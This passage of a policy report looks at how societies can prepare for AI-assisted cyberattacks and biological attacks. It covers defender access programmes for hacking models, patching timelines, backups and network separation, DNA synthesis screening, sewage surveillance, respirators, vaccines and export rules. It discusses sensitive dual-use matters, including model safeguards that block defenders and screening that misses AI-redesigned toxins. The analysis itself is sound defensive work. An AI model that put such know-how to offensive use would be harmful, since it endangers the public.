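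The case does show that a safeguard that judges only the text of a request can block a defender who is responding to an attack, and that an open model is one way around the problem. The developer of a closed model can also verify its customers in advance and relax the safeguards for defenders, but this works only for organisations that apply before they are attacked and are willing to send their logs to another company.

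One case can't show how much the open model added. Nobody ran the same log through a closed model with its safeguards off or gave it to analysts with ordinary software, and the comparison with days of work is the company's own estimate. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped. It has AI engineers and the chips to run a large model, and a hospital in the same position would probably have had neither. A successful investigation also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because that would require knowing how many attacks they make possible.

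### Early access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give selected defenders their strongest hacking models, or versions with fewer safeguards, before or instead of a general release. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Within about a month, they had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

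Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, and its running count shows how few of the discoveries have led to repairs. These are the figures that Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
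| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

In May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic attributed this low share partly to how recent the reports were, but in November the share of all reported flaws repaired was still only about 12%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the November count includes minor flaws and many new reports, but they give no sign that maintainers are catching up.

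Some of the reports may not be urgent. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. He also found that Anthropic's published lists were inconsistent, with 421 repaired flaws in one and 202 in another. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the data too, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive totals, so the number of repairs is a better measure of the benefit than the number of discoveries. The repairs are real and useful, though, and Garrity calls such tools incredibly valuable.

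The main obstacle is a shortage of people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many of these developers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its bug reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs so large that some bug-reporting programmes had to close, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool used by a vast number of devices.

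Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product repaired over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanner as fixed since March, though the total doesn't show how many were serious. For open-source projects, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits pay experts to check each report and prepare a repair before the report reaches a maintainer. A first five-day effort produced dozens of accepted repairs. This approach addresses the shortage directly, but it began with only about thirty projects, while Anthropic's reports concern 680.

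OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two levels since August. Approved defenders on the "Blue" level use a general model without the filters that normally screen hacking requests, for work such as incident response. The "Red" level adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose job is to test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, while the general model completed 1.5% with its filters and 2% without. Removing the filters made almost no difference to the riskiest requests because the model itself still refused them. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements. OpenAI has used the specialised model to find flaws in Chrome, which Google has fixed, and over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system.

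These programmes reach few of the people who need them. Glasswing's first partners included few from power, water or healthcare. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, mostly providers of critical infrastructure. It chose those where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. A small-town water company would not qualify, and might have nobody to use the model if it did. It can still benefit if the maker of its pumps or accounting software takes part and sends out fixes. OpenAI also supplies its models to security firms, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes defenders benefiting through products they already use.

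Defenders without access to a closed model have to wait for an open model of similar ability, which attackers get on the same day. The months between the closed and open models help these defenders only if someone else uses that time to repair their software.

### Is four to seven months long enough?

AISI described the lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models as a short window for defenders. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly they can find and repair vulnerabilities and update their systems. If a closed model reaches trusted defenders on day 0 and the lag holds, an open model will match it between about day 122 and day 213.

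Most of Glasswing's partners had each found hundreds of flaws within a month, so we can assume that they find a particular flaw on day 30. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to repair. Customers then have to install the repair. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the best available figure for how long that takes, from an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. For flaws that the American government lists as already under attack, the median time to patch them fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

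| Situation | Repair ready | Repair installed | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast supplier, typical customer | Day 44 | Day 87 | 35 days to spare | 126 days to spare |
| Supplier takes 90 days, typical customer | Day 120 | Day 163 | 41 days late | 50 days to spare |
| Fast supplier, plant that updates once a year | Day 44 | Day 226 on average | 104 days late | 13 days late |
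| Device whose maker no longer issues updates | Never | Never | Exposed | Exposed |

The second row uses 90 days because researchers customarily wait that long before publishing a flaw the supplier hasn't repaired. The average wait in the third row is about six months, assuming the repair arrives at a random point in the plant's year.

A good supplier with reasonably prompt customers can therefore finish in time, but the table overstates how many will. The 43-day median probably leaves out repairs that organisations never completed. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on the government's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Its data also stop in October 2025, before the discoveries of 2026. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, uses more than a billion repair records to argue that defenders are working harder than ever and still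 falling behind. His employer, Qualys, sells tools for managing such repairs, but the trend in the figures supports him. The workload has since grown. In July, as Uren reports, the maintainers of Linux disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably because of AI.

Maintainers also can't repair a flaw until they know about it. In early November, Anthropic had nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported to a maintainer. Outside firms confirmed most of the possible flaws they checked, so thousands of the unreported ones are probably real. An attacker with a similar open model could find some of them independently.

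Attackers do not always wait for better models, either. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. In 2018, the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch. In 2024 it came one day before the patch, and in 2025 seven days before. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few very early attacks can pull it down. Patching remains worthwhile because more attackers arrive later. In one case from 2025, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch was released, and three more did so afterwards.

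A repair can even help those later attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Open models have so far been weak at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Once they improve, organisations will have less time to install each repair, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, is a good example of how a hospital can fail to patch a flaw in time. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier, which is longer than Verizon's median time for patching, but the program still disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that hospitals cancelled 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million.

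Old industrial equipment is harder to protect. The controllers that open valves and run pumps often stay in service for twenty years or more, and some outlast their maker's support or the maker itself. Where an update exists, installing it may require stopping the plant and testing everything again, so an operator may reasonably decide that a faulty update is a greater danger than a hacker. Where no update exists, faster discovery of flaws by AI makes the equipment less safe, because attackers can use the new flaws and the operator has no fix to install.

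### Defences that need no AI

An organisation that can't repair every flaw in time can still limit what an intruder does with one. The measures for doing this are old and mostly dull, but the evidence from recent attacks favours them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the great majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google.

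Backups matter most against ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organisation's data until it pays, so criminals now try to destroy the backups first. In July 2026 someone with a valid login wiped Romania's entire land registry and its backups after failing to extort money from the agency. Officials could not record property sales or prove who owned what. Kutscher advises organisations to keep backups under a separate login system and on storage where nobody can alter them.

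In a 2024 survey of organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks, the security company Sophos found that the median recovery cost was $3 million where the attackers had reached the backups and $375,000 where they had not. Organisations with safe backups were probably better run in other ways too, and Sophos sells security products, so the backups may account for only part of the eightfold difference. But a copy on a disconnected disk is cheap, and it works even against an intruder who uses a flaw nobody else has found.

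Network separation keeps an intruder in one part of an organisation from reaching the rest. It is the main protection for a controller that will never get another update, because the operator can put it on a network that the office computers and the internet can't reach. The evidence for separation comes mostly from cases where it was missing or doubtful. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers in 2021, the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days, partly because it feared the attackers could reach the pipeline's controls. Separation costs money to maintain, since engineers want data from the plant and suppliers want to service machines remotely, and each new connection weakens it.

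If an intruder reaches the controls, staff may still be able to run the plant by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored power manually within about six hours, though the control systems took much longer to repair. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched many plants to manual operation after a ransomware attack in 2019 and refused to pay the ransom, but the attack still cost it roughly $70 million. Manual operation limits the damage only where manual switches still exist and staff know how to use them, and automation tends to remove both the switches and the skills.

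Safer programming languages prevent flaws from getting into software in the first place. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in a place it shouldn't. At least three of the five most common types of flaw on the American government's list are memory errors. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Google began writing new parts of its Android phone system in such languages, without rewriting most of the old code, and the share of Android's flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This is unusually good evidence of a lasting improvement, but the improvement took five years at one of the world's richest software companies, and safer languages don't protect against stolen passwords.

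Organisations often discover only during an attack that their recovery plan doesn't work. When criminals attacked the British Library in 2023, it had safe copies of its digital collections, but the attack destroyed the servers it needed to restore them, and much of its old software could not run on new servers. A drill in which staff try to rebuild a system from its backups would probably have revealed this. In IBM's 2022 survey, data breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at organisations that had a response team and tested their plan, compared with $5.92 million at those that did neither. Better-run organisations are more likely to hold drills, so the drills may not explain the whole difference.

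Drills also show how quickly people can act at night or on a weekend. Kutscher reports that one group often breaks into a network and then hands it over to another, which does the damage. The median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

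### Hospitals, utilities and small firms

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender responds when attackers invest more. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most organisations do not. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Two-factor login is cheap, and Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of an account being taken over by about 99%. However, criminals increasingly phone help desks and talk staff into bypassing it.

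Murphy and Stone think this neglect has been fairly rational. Skilled attackers are scarce and face some risk of arrest, so they choose targets that pay well. If a criminal expects to earn $200 on average from attacking a dental practice, hiring a hacker for two days would lose money. But an automated attempt that costs $50 would make a profit, and the criminal could repeat it against thousands of practices. Kimi K3.1 Pro's $42 attack in AISI's tests suggests that costs are already close to the point where being small no longer protects an organization, at least if nobody is monitoring its network.

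The owners also have less reason to spend more because they bear only part of the loss. A shop that loses its customers' card numbers seldom pays for all the fraud that follows. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Yet a hospital that buys a new network instead of a new scanner gets little credit for the deaths that the network prevents.

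Small utilities may be furthest behind. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic security requirements. Some violations were missing documents, but inspectors also found systems that still used the manufacturer's default password. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran apparently used a default password to get into a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. Neither carrying out nor preventing that attack required an advanced model. A utility with one part-time technician would gain more from equipment that forces its owner to set a new password, and from a supplier who installs updates, than from access to Mythos.

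## How can societies prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks?

A software company can write a fix once and copy it to every customer at almost no cost. In a biological attack, copying favors the attacker, because a contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects and spreads to others, while defenders have to make, ship and inject every dose of vaccine.

This difference is behind Dario Amodei's fear, in the July statement that Anthropic published, that models may help people turn viruses into weapons "with widely available materials" long before a defence is ready. His example of a defence that takes years is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded Covid-19 vaccine development in 2020. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but "years" is fair if the defence includes distributing them, since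 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

The phrase "widely available materials" is easier to dispute. An attacker with good instructions still needs equipment, skill and experiments that work. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks failed. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, people with a language model completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. Neither case is a reliable guide to the future, because the cult had no AI and the trial used models from mid-2025. The UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), also warns that AI and robotic laboratories are making the skills for high-risk research easier to obtain.

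Still, a biological attack involves physical steps at which defenders can intervene, unlike a cyberattack that requires only a laptop. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, add that good defences and the ability to trace an attack to its source can both discourage attacks. Such deterrence should work better on governments than on people who want mass death and don't expect to survive.

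### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories that need a piece of DNA send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* treats synthesis as the point where a digital design becomes physical material. Screening software compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an employee reviews any match. As part of screening, the company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.

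AI has made it harder to screen DNA for dangerous sequences. Design tools can propose a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a very different sequence, so software that searches for close matches can miss it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs on short pieces of such redesigned sequences. Developers had already updated all four to cope with AI designs. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and newer versions of the other two did better than earlier ones. Horvitz still thinks screeners urgently need methods that don't depend on sequence alone.

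Developers of AI protein-design tools could add a hidden watermark to the proteins their tools generate. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that does this without spoiling the proteins' function. A DNA synthesis company could then recognise a design from a tool that uses the watermark. A missing watermark would not show whether a protein was AI-generated, however, since natural proteins have none and people who run an open design tool themselves could leave it out.

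Screening software is only useful if suppliers run it and act on the results. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that it had ordered disguised pieces of a pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order. That test came before the latest software and rules, but it is the best public evidence of how suppliers behave when nobody has warned them. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

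The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has said that its members, who screen voluntarily, account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure measures something different from Sentinel Bio's first target, though the two sound similar. A few big firms can hold most of the capacity while many small ones sell without checking, and an attacker needs only one of those small firms. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want suppliers' practices kept secret enough that a criminal can't tell which firm might let an order through.

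Screening is cheap by national security standards. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software has lowered the cost for small firms. The benefit figure depends on how likely and how deadly an attack would be without screening, neither of which anyone can measure. But if screening prevented even one pandemic in several centuries, it would easily pay for itself.

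### What the law requires

RAND compares three ways for a government to expand screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public research funding, and a legal requirement for every supplier. In late 2026, Britain relied on guidance, the United States had chosen conditions on funding, and the European Union was considering a legal requirement.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
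| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, not yet law | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024, with legislation under consideration | Nobody |
| China | General biosecurity law of 2021, with no explicit duty to screen DNA orders | Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents, who must register purchases |

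NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a U.S. policy that will require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Government testers will place trial orders to check that suppliers comply. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

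The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Thousands of scientists already have older machines, though, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them but doesn't require it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on this gap. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so screening can't cover every method.

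The largest gap in American screening rules is privately funded work. A firm that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy and undercut competitors that pay for screening. A House bill and a Senate bill would require screening in more of the market, but they must start again if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. Support for mandatory screening is unusually wide. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA companies, among the signatories of a June open letter. The DNA companies have a commercial motive, because many of them already pay for screening and a legal duty would make their rivals pay too. Their interest mostly matches the public's, as long as the rules don't become so elaborate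 that only large firms can follow them.

NIST may also lack the money for its new duties, which the policy makes subject to available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that the institute has a lot to do in a short time, but he called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. According to the Council of the EU's website, national screening rules differ or don't exist. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes proposed duties to screen and report for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, and an advisory group that would watch for new dangers, including AI models used in biology. The European Parliament's official summary, *European Biotech Act*, confirms that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have an equal say in the decision. By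 June 2026, the ministers had agreed a negotiating position only on a companion law about genetically modified microbes and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*. The screening duty therefore still had to go through most of the legislative process.

The UK government published its voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and in July 2026 it promised to decide within a year whether to require screening by law. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that ministers were considering changing existing laws, but that British rules can achieve little unless other centres of DNA production adopt similar ones.

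China is the least certain case. Its biosecurity law lets the state trace purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, which could catch some of the buyers that DNA screening would catch. Some large suppliers with factories in China also screen voluntarily, but it is unclear whether any later Chinese rule makes DNA screening compulsory. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That is plausible for a large exporter in Shanghai, but less so for a small firm that sells only domestically.

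### Finding an outbreak early

If an attacker releases a pathogen, the next defence is to detect the outbreak early. Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have unexplained symptoms, and by then many more people may be infected. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak sooner, because people shed many viruses before they see a doctor or without ever falling ill.

In 2022, routine sewage tests found poliovirus spreading in London, although nobody had reported a case of paralysis. Health officials responded by offering extra vaccine to children aged one to nine. But the testers were looking for a known virus, and existing tests might not detect an engineered pathogen.

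Metagenomic sequencing can detect new pathogens because it reads all the genetic material in a sample and sorts it afterwards. But most of that material comes from people, food and harmless bacteria. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, a laboratory that read a hundred million fragments would expect to find about ten from the virus, and would then have to recognise them as new. The pathogen makes up a larger share of the material in patient samples, but these are only available once someone is ill enough to go to a hospital that does the sequencing.

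The value of an early warning comes from exponential growth. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten infections and doubles every five days. After 60 days there would be 40,960 infections. If the authorities acted 20 days sooner, on day 40, they would face 2,560, a sixteenth as many, because the outbreak would have had four fewer doublings. With ten contacts for each infection, tracing everyone would mean finding about 26,000 people instead of 410,000. The gain depends on how quickly the disease spreads:

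| Infections double every | Infections left if authorities act 20 days sooner | If they act 2 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | 63% |
| 5 days | 6% | 76% |
| 10 days | 25% | 87% |

These percentages describe the moment when the authorities act, not the final toll. If the response stops the spread, starting early prevents most of the infections that would occur with a late start. But the same number of people may eventually fall ill, only some weeks later, if the response slows the spread just a little. The example also assumes that officials act on the signal, but a few unusual fragments in a sewage sample may not persuade a minister to close an airport.

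Britain's health security agency can collect and analyse sewage at 31 sites and test it for 12 priority pathogens. Eighteen National Health Service (NHS) sites are setting up metagenomic testing for patients with severe respiratory illness, and the government wants 30. These tests take seven hours on average to produce a diagnosis, compared with two or three days for standard tests. According to the table's middle row, saving about two days would reduce infections by roughly a quarter, though noticing an outbreak weeks earlier would help much more.

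Eight large hospital sites also send data to a national platform that looks for trends. The system detected suspected disease-causing microbes more than 90% of the time in about 900 samples from last winter. This shows that it works on sick patients with mostly familiar infections, but is only indirect evidence that it would spot an engineered pathogen in the first few cases. Those cases would probably appear outside the eight sites, since England alone has about 200 NHS trusts.

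Testing sewage for pathogens is fairly cheap. The American government's national programme, which mostly looks for known pathogens, cost about $125 million in 2025, or less than 40 cents per resident. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample costs more than testing it for known pathogens. The main gap is coverage, followed by the harder problem of deciding in advance which signals will trigger which responses.

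Sewage from a large district mixes the waste of thousands of people, so it reveals little about any one of them. A sample from a single building reveals more, and the British government notes that sewage samples could also reveal illicit chemicals. Rules that limit testing to disease would help keep the public's trust. Patient samples need stronger protection because they contain the patient's DNA and come with a medical record.

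### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators work even before anyone has identified the pathogen. The American N95 standard requires a mask's material to stop at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to filter. A mask protects the wearer less if it fits badly, and people have to wear it for it to help. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed symptomatic infections were about 11% lower in villages that received surgical masks. Better masks and wider use would presumably prevent more infections, but no trial has tested that on a similar scale.

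A reusable respirator with replaceable filters can last for years. At an assumed price of $30 each, it would cost $300 million to equip ten million nurses, drivers, power workers and others whose absence would stop essential services. Buying in a panic costs far more. The British health department spent £12.1 billion on protective equipment in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and wrote off £8.7 billion of it, more than half of that because prices later fell.

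Stockpiles usually fail because governments let them run down. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced only a small part of them when Covid-19 arrived. The British government now plans to replenish its stocks and arrange supply contracts in advance. It is also revising its distribution plans, which matter just as much because places such as care homes need respirators from the first day of an outbreak.

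Buildings can protect people who aren't wearing protective equipment. Fans bring in outdoor air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling or in the ducts inactivate microbes. Researchers in Lima piped air from a tuberculosis ward to cages of guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, but fewer than 10% did when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. Evidence from everyday buildings is weaker. A trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about a tenth fewer respiratory infections while ultraviolet lamps were on, but the difference could be due to chance. Residents also catch infections at close range and in rooms without lamps, which may be why the effect was so much smaller than in Lima.

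Even a moderate effect could matter because it would slow every generation of infections. If cleaner air stretched the doubling time from five days to ten, an outbreak that would have grown 256-fold in 40 days would grow 16-fold. This example illustrates the potential benefit and is not a forecast, since no existing study shows that clean air could slow a pandemic that much.

A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars, while rebuilding an old school's ventilation can cost hundreds of times more. American engineers published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a local authority adopts it, and few buildings meet it. The owner pays for the equipment while tenants, customers and the people they might have infected get most of the benefit, so the market alone will probably provide too little clean air. Toner's 2025 list of biological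 defences to build before dangerous capabilities spread includes screening, disease detection, protective equipment and medical countermeasures, but not cleaner air. She offered the list as a non-expert's sketch, and clean air should be added because it requires no warning of an attack and does not identify anyone. If it works as well as its supporters hope, it also reduces colds and flu in years without an attack.

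### Tests, drugs and vaccines

Laboratories can design a test within days of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, but producing enough tests takes longer. Britain has set up a laboratory, Amplify, that will be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours when it is fully ready. Even running day and night, it would need almost five years to test each of the country's 69 million people once. It can therefore confirm cases and track an outbreak's early spread, but testing a whole population requires cheap home kits. The government has identified domestic manufacturers for rapid tests and plans trial products for priority pathogens.

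Existing drugs can be the quickest treatment for a new disease. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and took about three months to show that dexamethasone, an old and cheap steroid, cut deaths by around a third among Covid-19 patients on ventilators. It was fast because hospitals across the country enrolled patients in one simple trial. There may be no such drug for the next disease, and few antivirals work against many kinds of virus. Developing more of them before an attack would take years, and companies have little commercial reason to do it because they would sell few doses until an outbreak began.

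Vaccines protect people before they are infected, and they were a great success in the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 65 days later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. Researchers estimate that vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, cost roughly $18 billion, a small sum for such a benefit. But the scientists had a head start from years of work on related viruses, and decades of attempts have produced no vaccine for some other viruses.

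The 100 Days Mission, an international effort that Britain and other rich countries support, aims to have a vaccine authorised and ready for large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In that time, a fast outbreak that doubled every five days could grow from 100 infections to about 100 million if nothing slowed it. Producing and delivering the vaccine would take months more, so early detection, respirators and cleaner air would have to hold the outbreak back until people could be vaccinated.

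AI may shorten the first part of this timetable. The British government reports that a Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, meant to protect against a family of viruses, including mutated strains. If such vaccines work, doctors could give them before an attack. In October the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen biological defences, with up to £300 million of government money and company commitments. But AI can't shorten the weeks a volunteer's body needs to respond to a vaccine, and it won't by itself provide refrigerated storage in countries that have none. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation because they help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate.

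### Which defences can be ready in time?

The best open models trail closed ones by about 4 to 7 months in hacking. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the range across abilities at 3 to 12 months. Nobody has measured this lag for biology. Even filtering biology out of an open model's training data would only delay the spread of dangerous biological abilities if another developer did not do the same. The following division is a rough judgement that assumes governments have the money and want to move quickly.

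| Defence | Possible within months | Takes years | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Checks at existing suppliers | Replacing old benchtop machines, agreement between countries | Sellers record customers and orders |
| Disease detection | More sewage sites, tests for known pathogens | A national network that can recognise unknown ones | Small for pooled sewage, larger for patients |
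| Protective equipment | Stockpiles for essential workers | New factories | None |
| Indoor air | Portable filters | Better ventilation in most public buildings | None |
| Tests and drugs | Trials of existing drugs, more laboratory capacity | New drugs against many viruses | Results identify individuals |
| Vaccines | First doses against a familiar type of virus | Vaccines for whole virus families, worldwide delivery | Medical records |

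"Within months" can still be too slow. The American screening policy takes 340 days to come fully into force, which is longer than the lag in hacking and close to the top of the Singapore Consensus range. It also arrived 15 months after its deadline. If governments wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability, anything in the third column will be late, so they have to begin while the danger is still a forecast. Starting early is easier to justify for defences that also prevent ordinary illness than for those that are useful only in an attack.

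Some of these defences are also better for privacy than others. Respirators and filters collect no information, and investing in them reduces a government's need to find every plotter before an attack. Sampling the air in crowded places, which Britain plans to try, poses a privacy risk that filtering doesn't, because the samples can contain human DNA.

### Export rules that slow the testers

Defenders can begin early only if somebody recognises a dangerous capability in a closed model, and American export law can hinder this. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the law treats giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An American in Manhattan who shows a Canadian colleague a model's confidential answers about a dangerous pathogen may therefore need a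 licence.

Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. Specialists in the United States, Switzerland and Britain together exposed and helped repair a weakness that AI design tools had created in DNA screening. A licence to work with foreign experts can take a month or more, but AI companies often try to finish their tests in weeks. A company still waiting for a licence can delay its model, leave out the foreign experts or risk prosecution. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House that these licensing rules were obstructing safety tests.

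Exemptions in the rules narrow the problem. Much published research is exempt, and the Commerce Department requires no licence to share certain biological technology with citizens of 43 mostly allied countries. The State Department's rules on military information are stricter and have no such country-based exemption for biological agents, even for Britain, Canada and Australia. Either department can approve several years of repeated exchanges at once, so a company that plans ahead can avoid applying for every test.

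Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls. A developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, which gives it a reason to test the model carefully before release. They propose that both departments confirm that honest safety testing is lawful, answer licence requests by a fixed deadline, and exempt approved organisations that work with specialists from low-risk countries. Those organisations would have to screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

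## How should the defences be combined and governed?

An attack that uses an open model can fail at several points, and different people control each one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) sorts the possible measures by which of five stages they act on: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Bans, release licences and built-in safeguards act on the first two stages. The paper calls measures that act on the last three "adaptation", and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

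Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to one person) to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. If the emails arrive anyway, it can defend itself by training staff to recognise them and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal still steals the designs and sells them to a foreign government, false documents that the company has mixed in with the real ones can reduce what the buyer gains.

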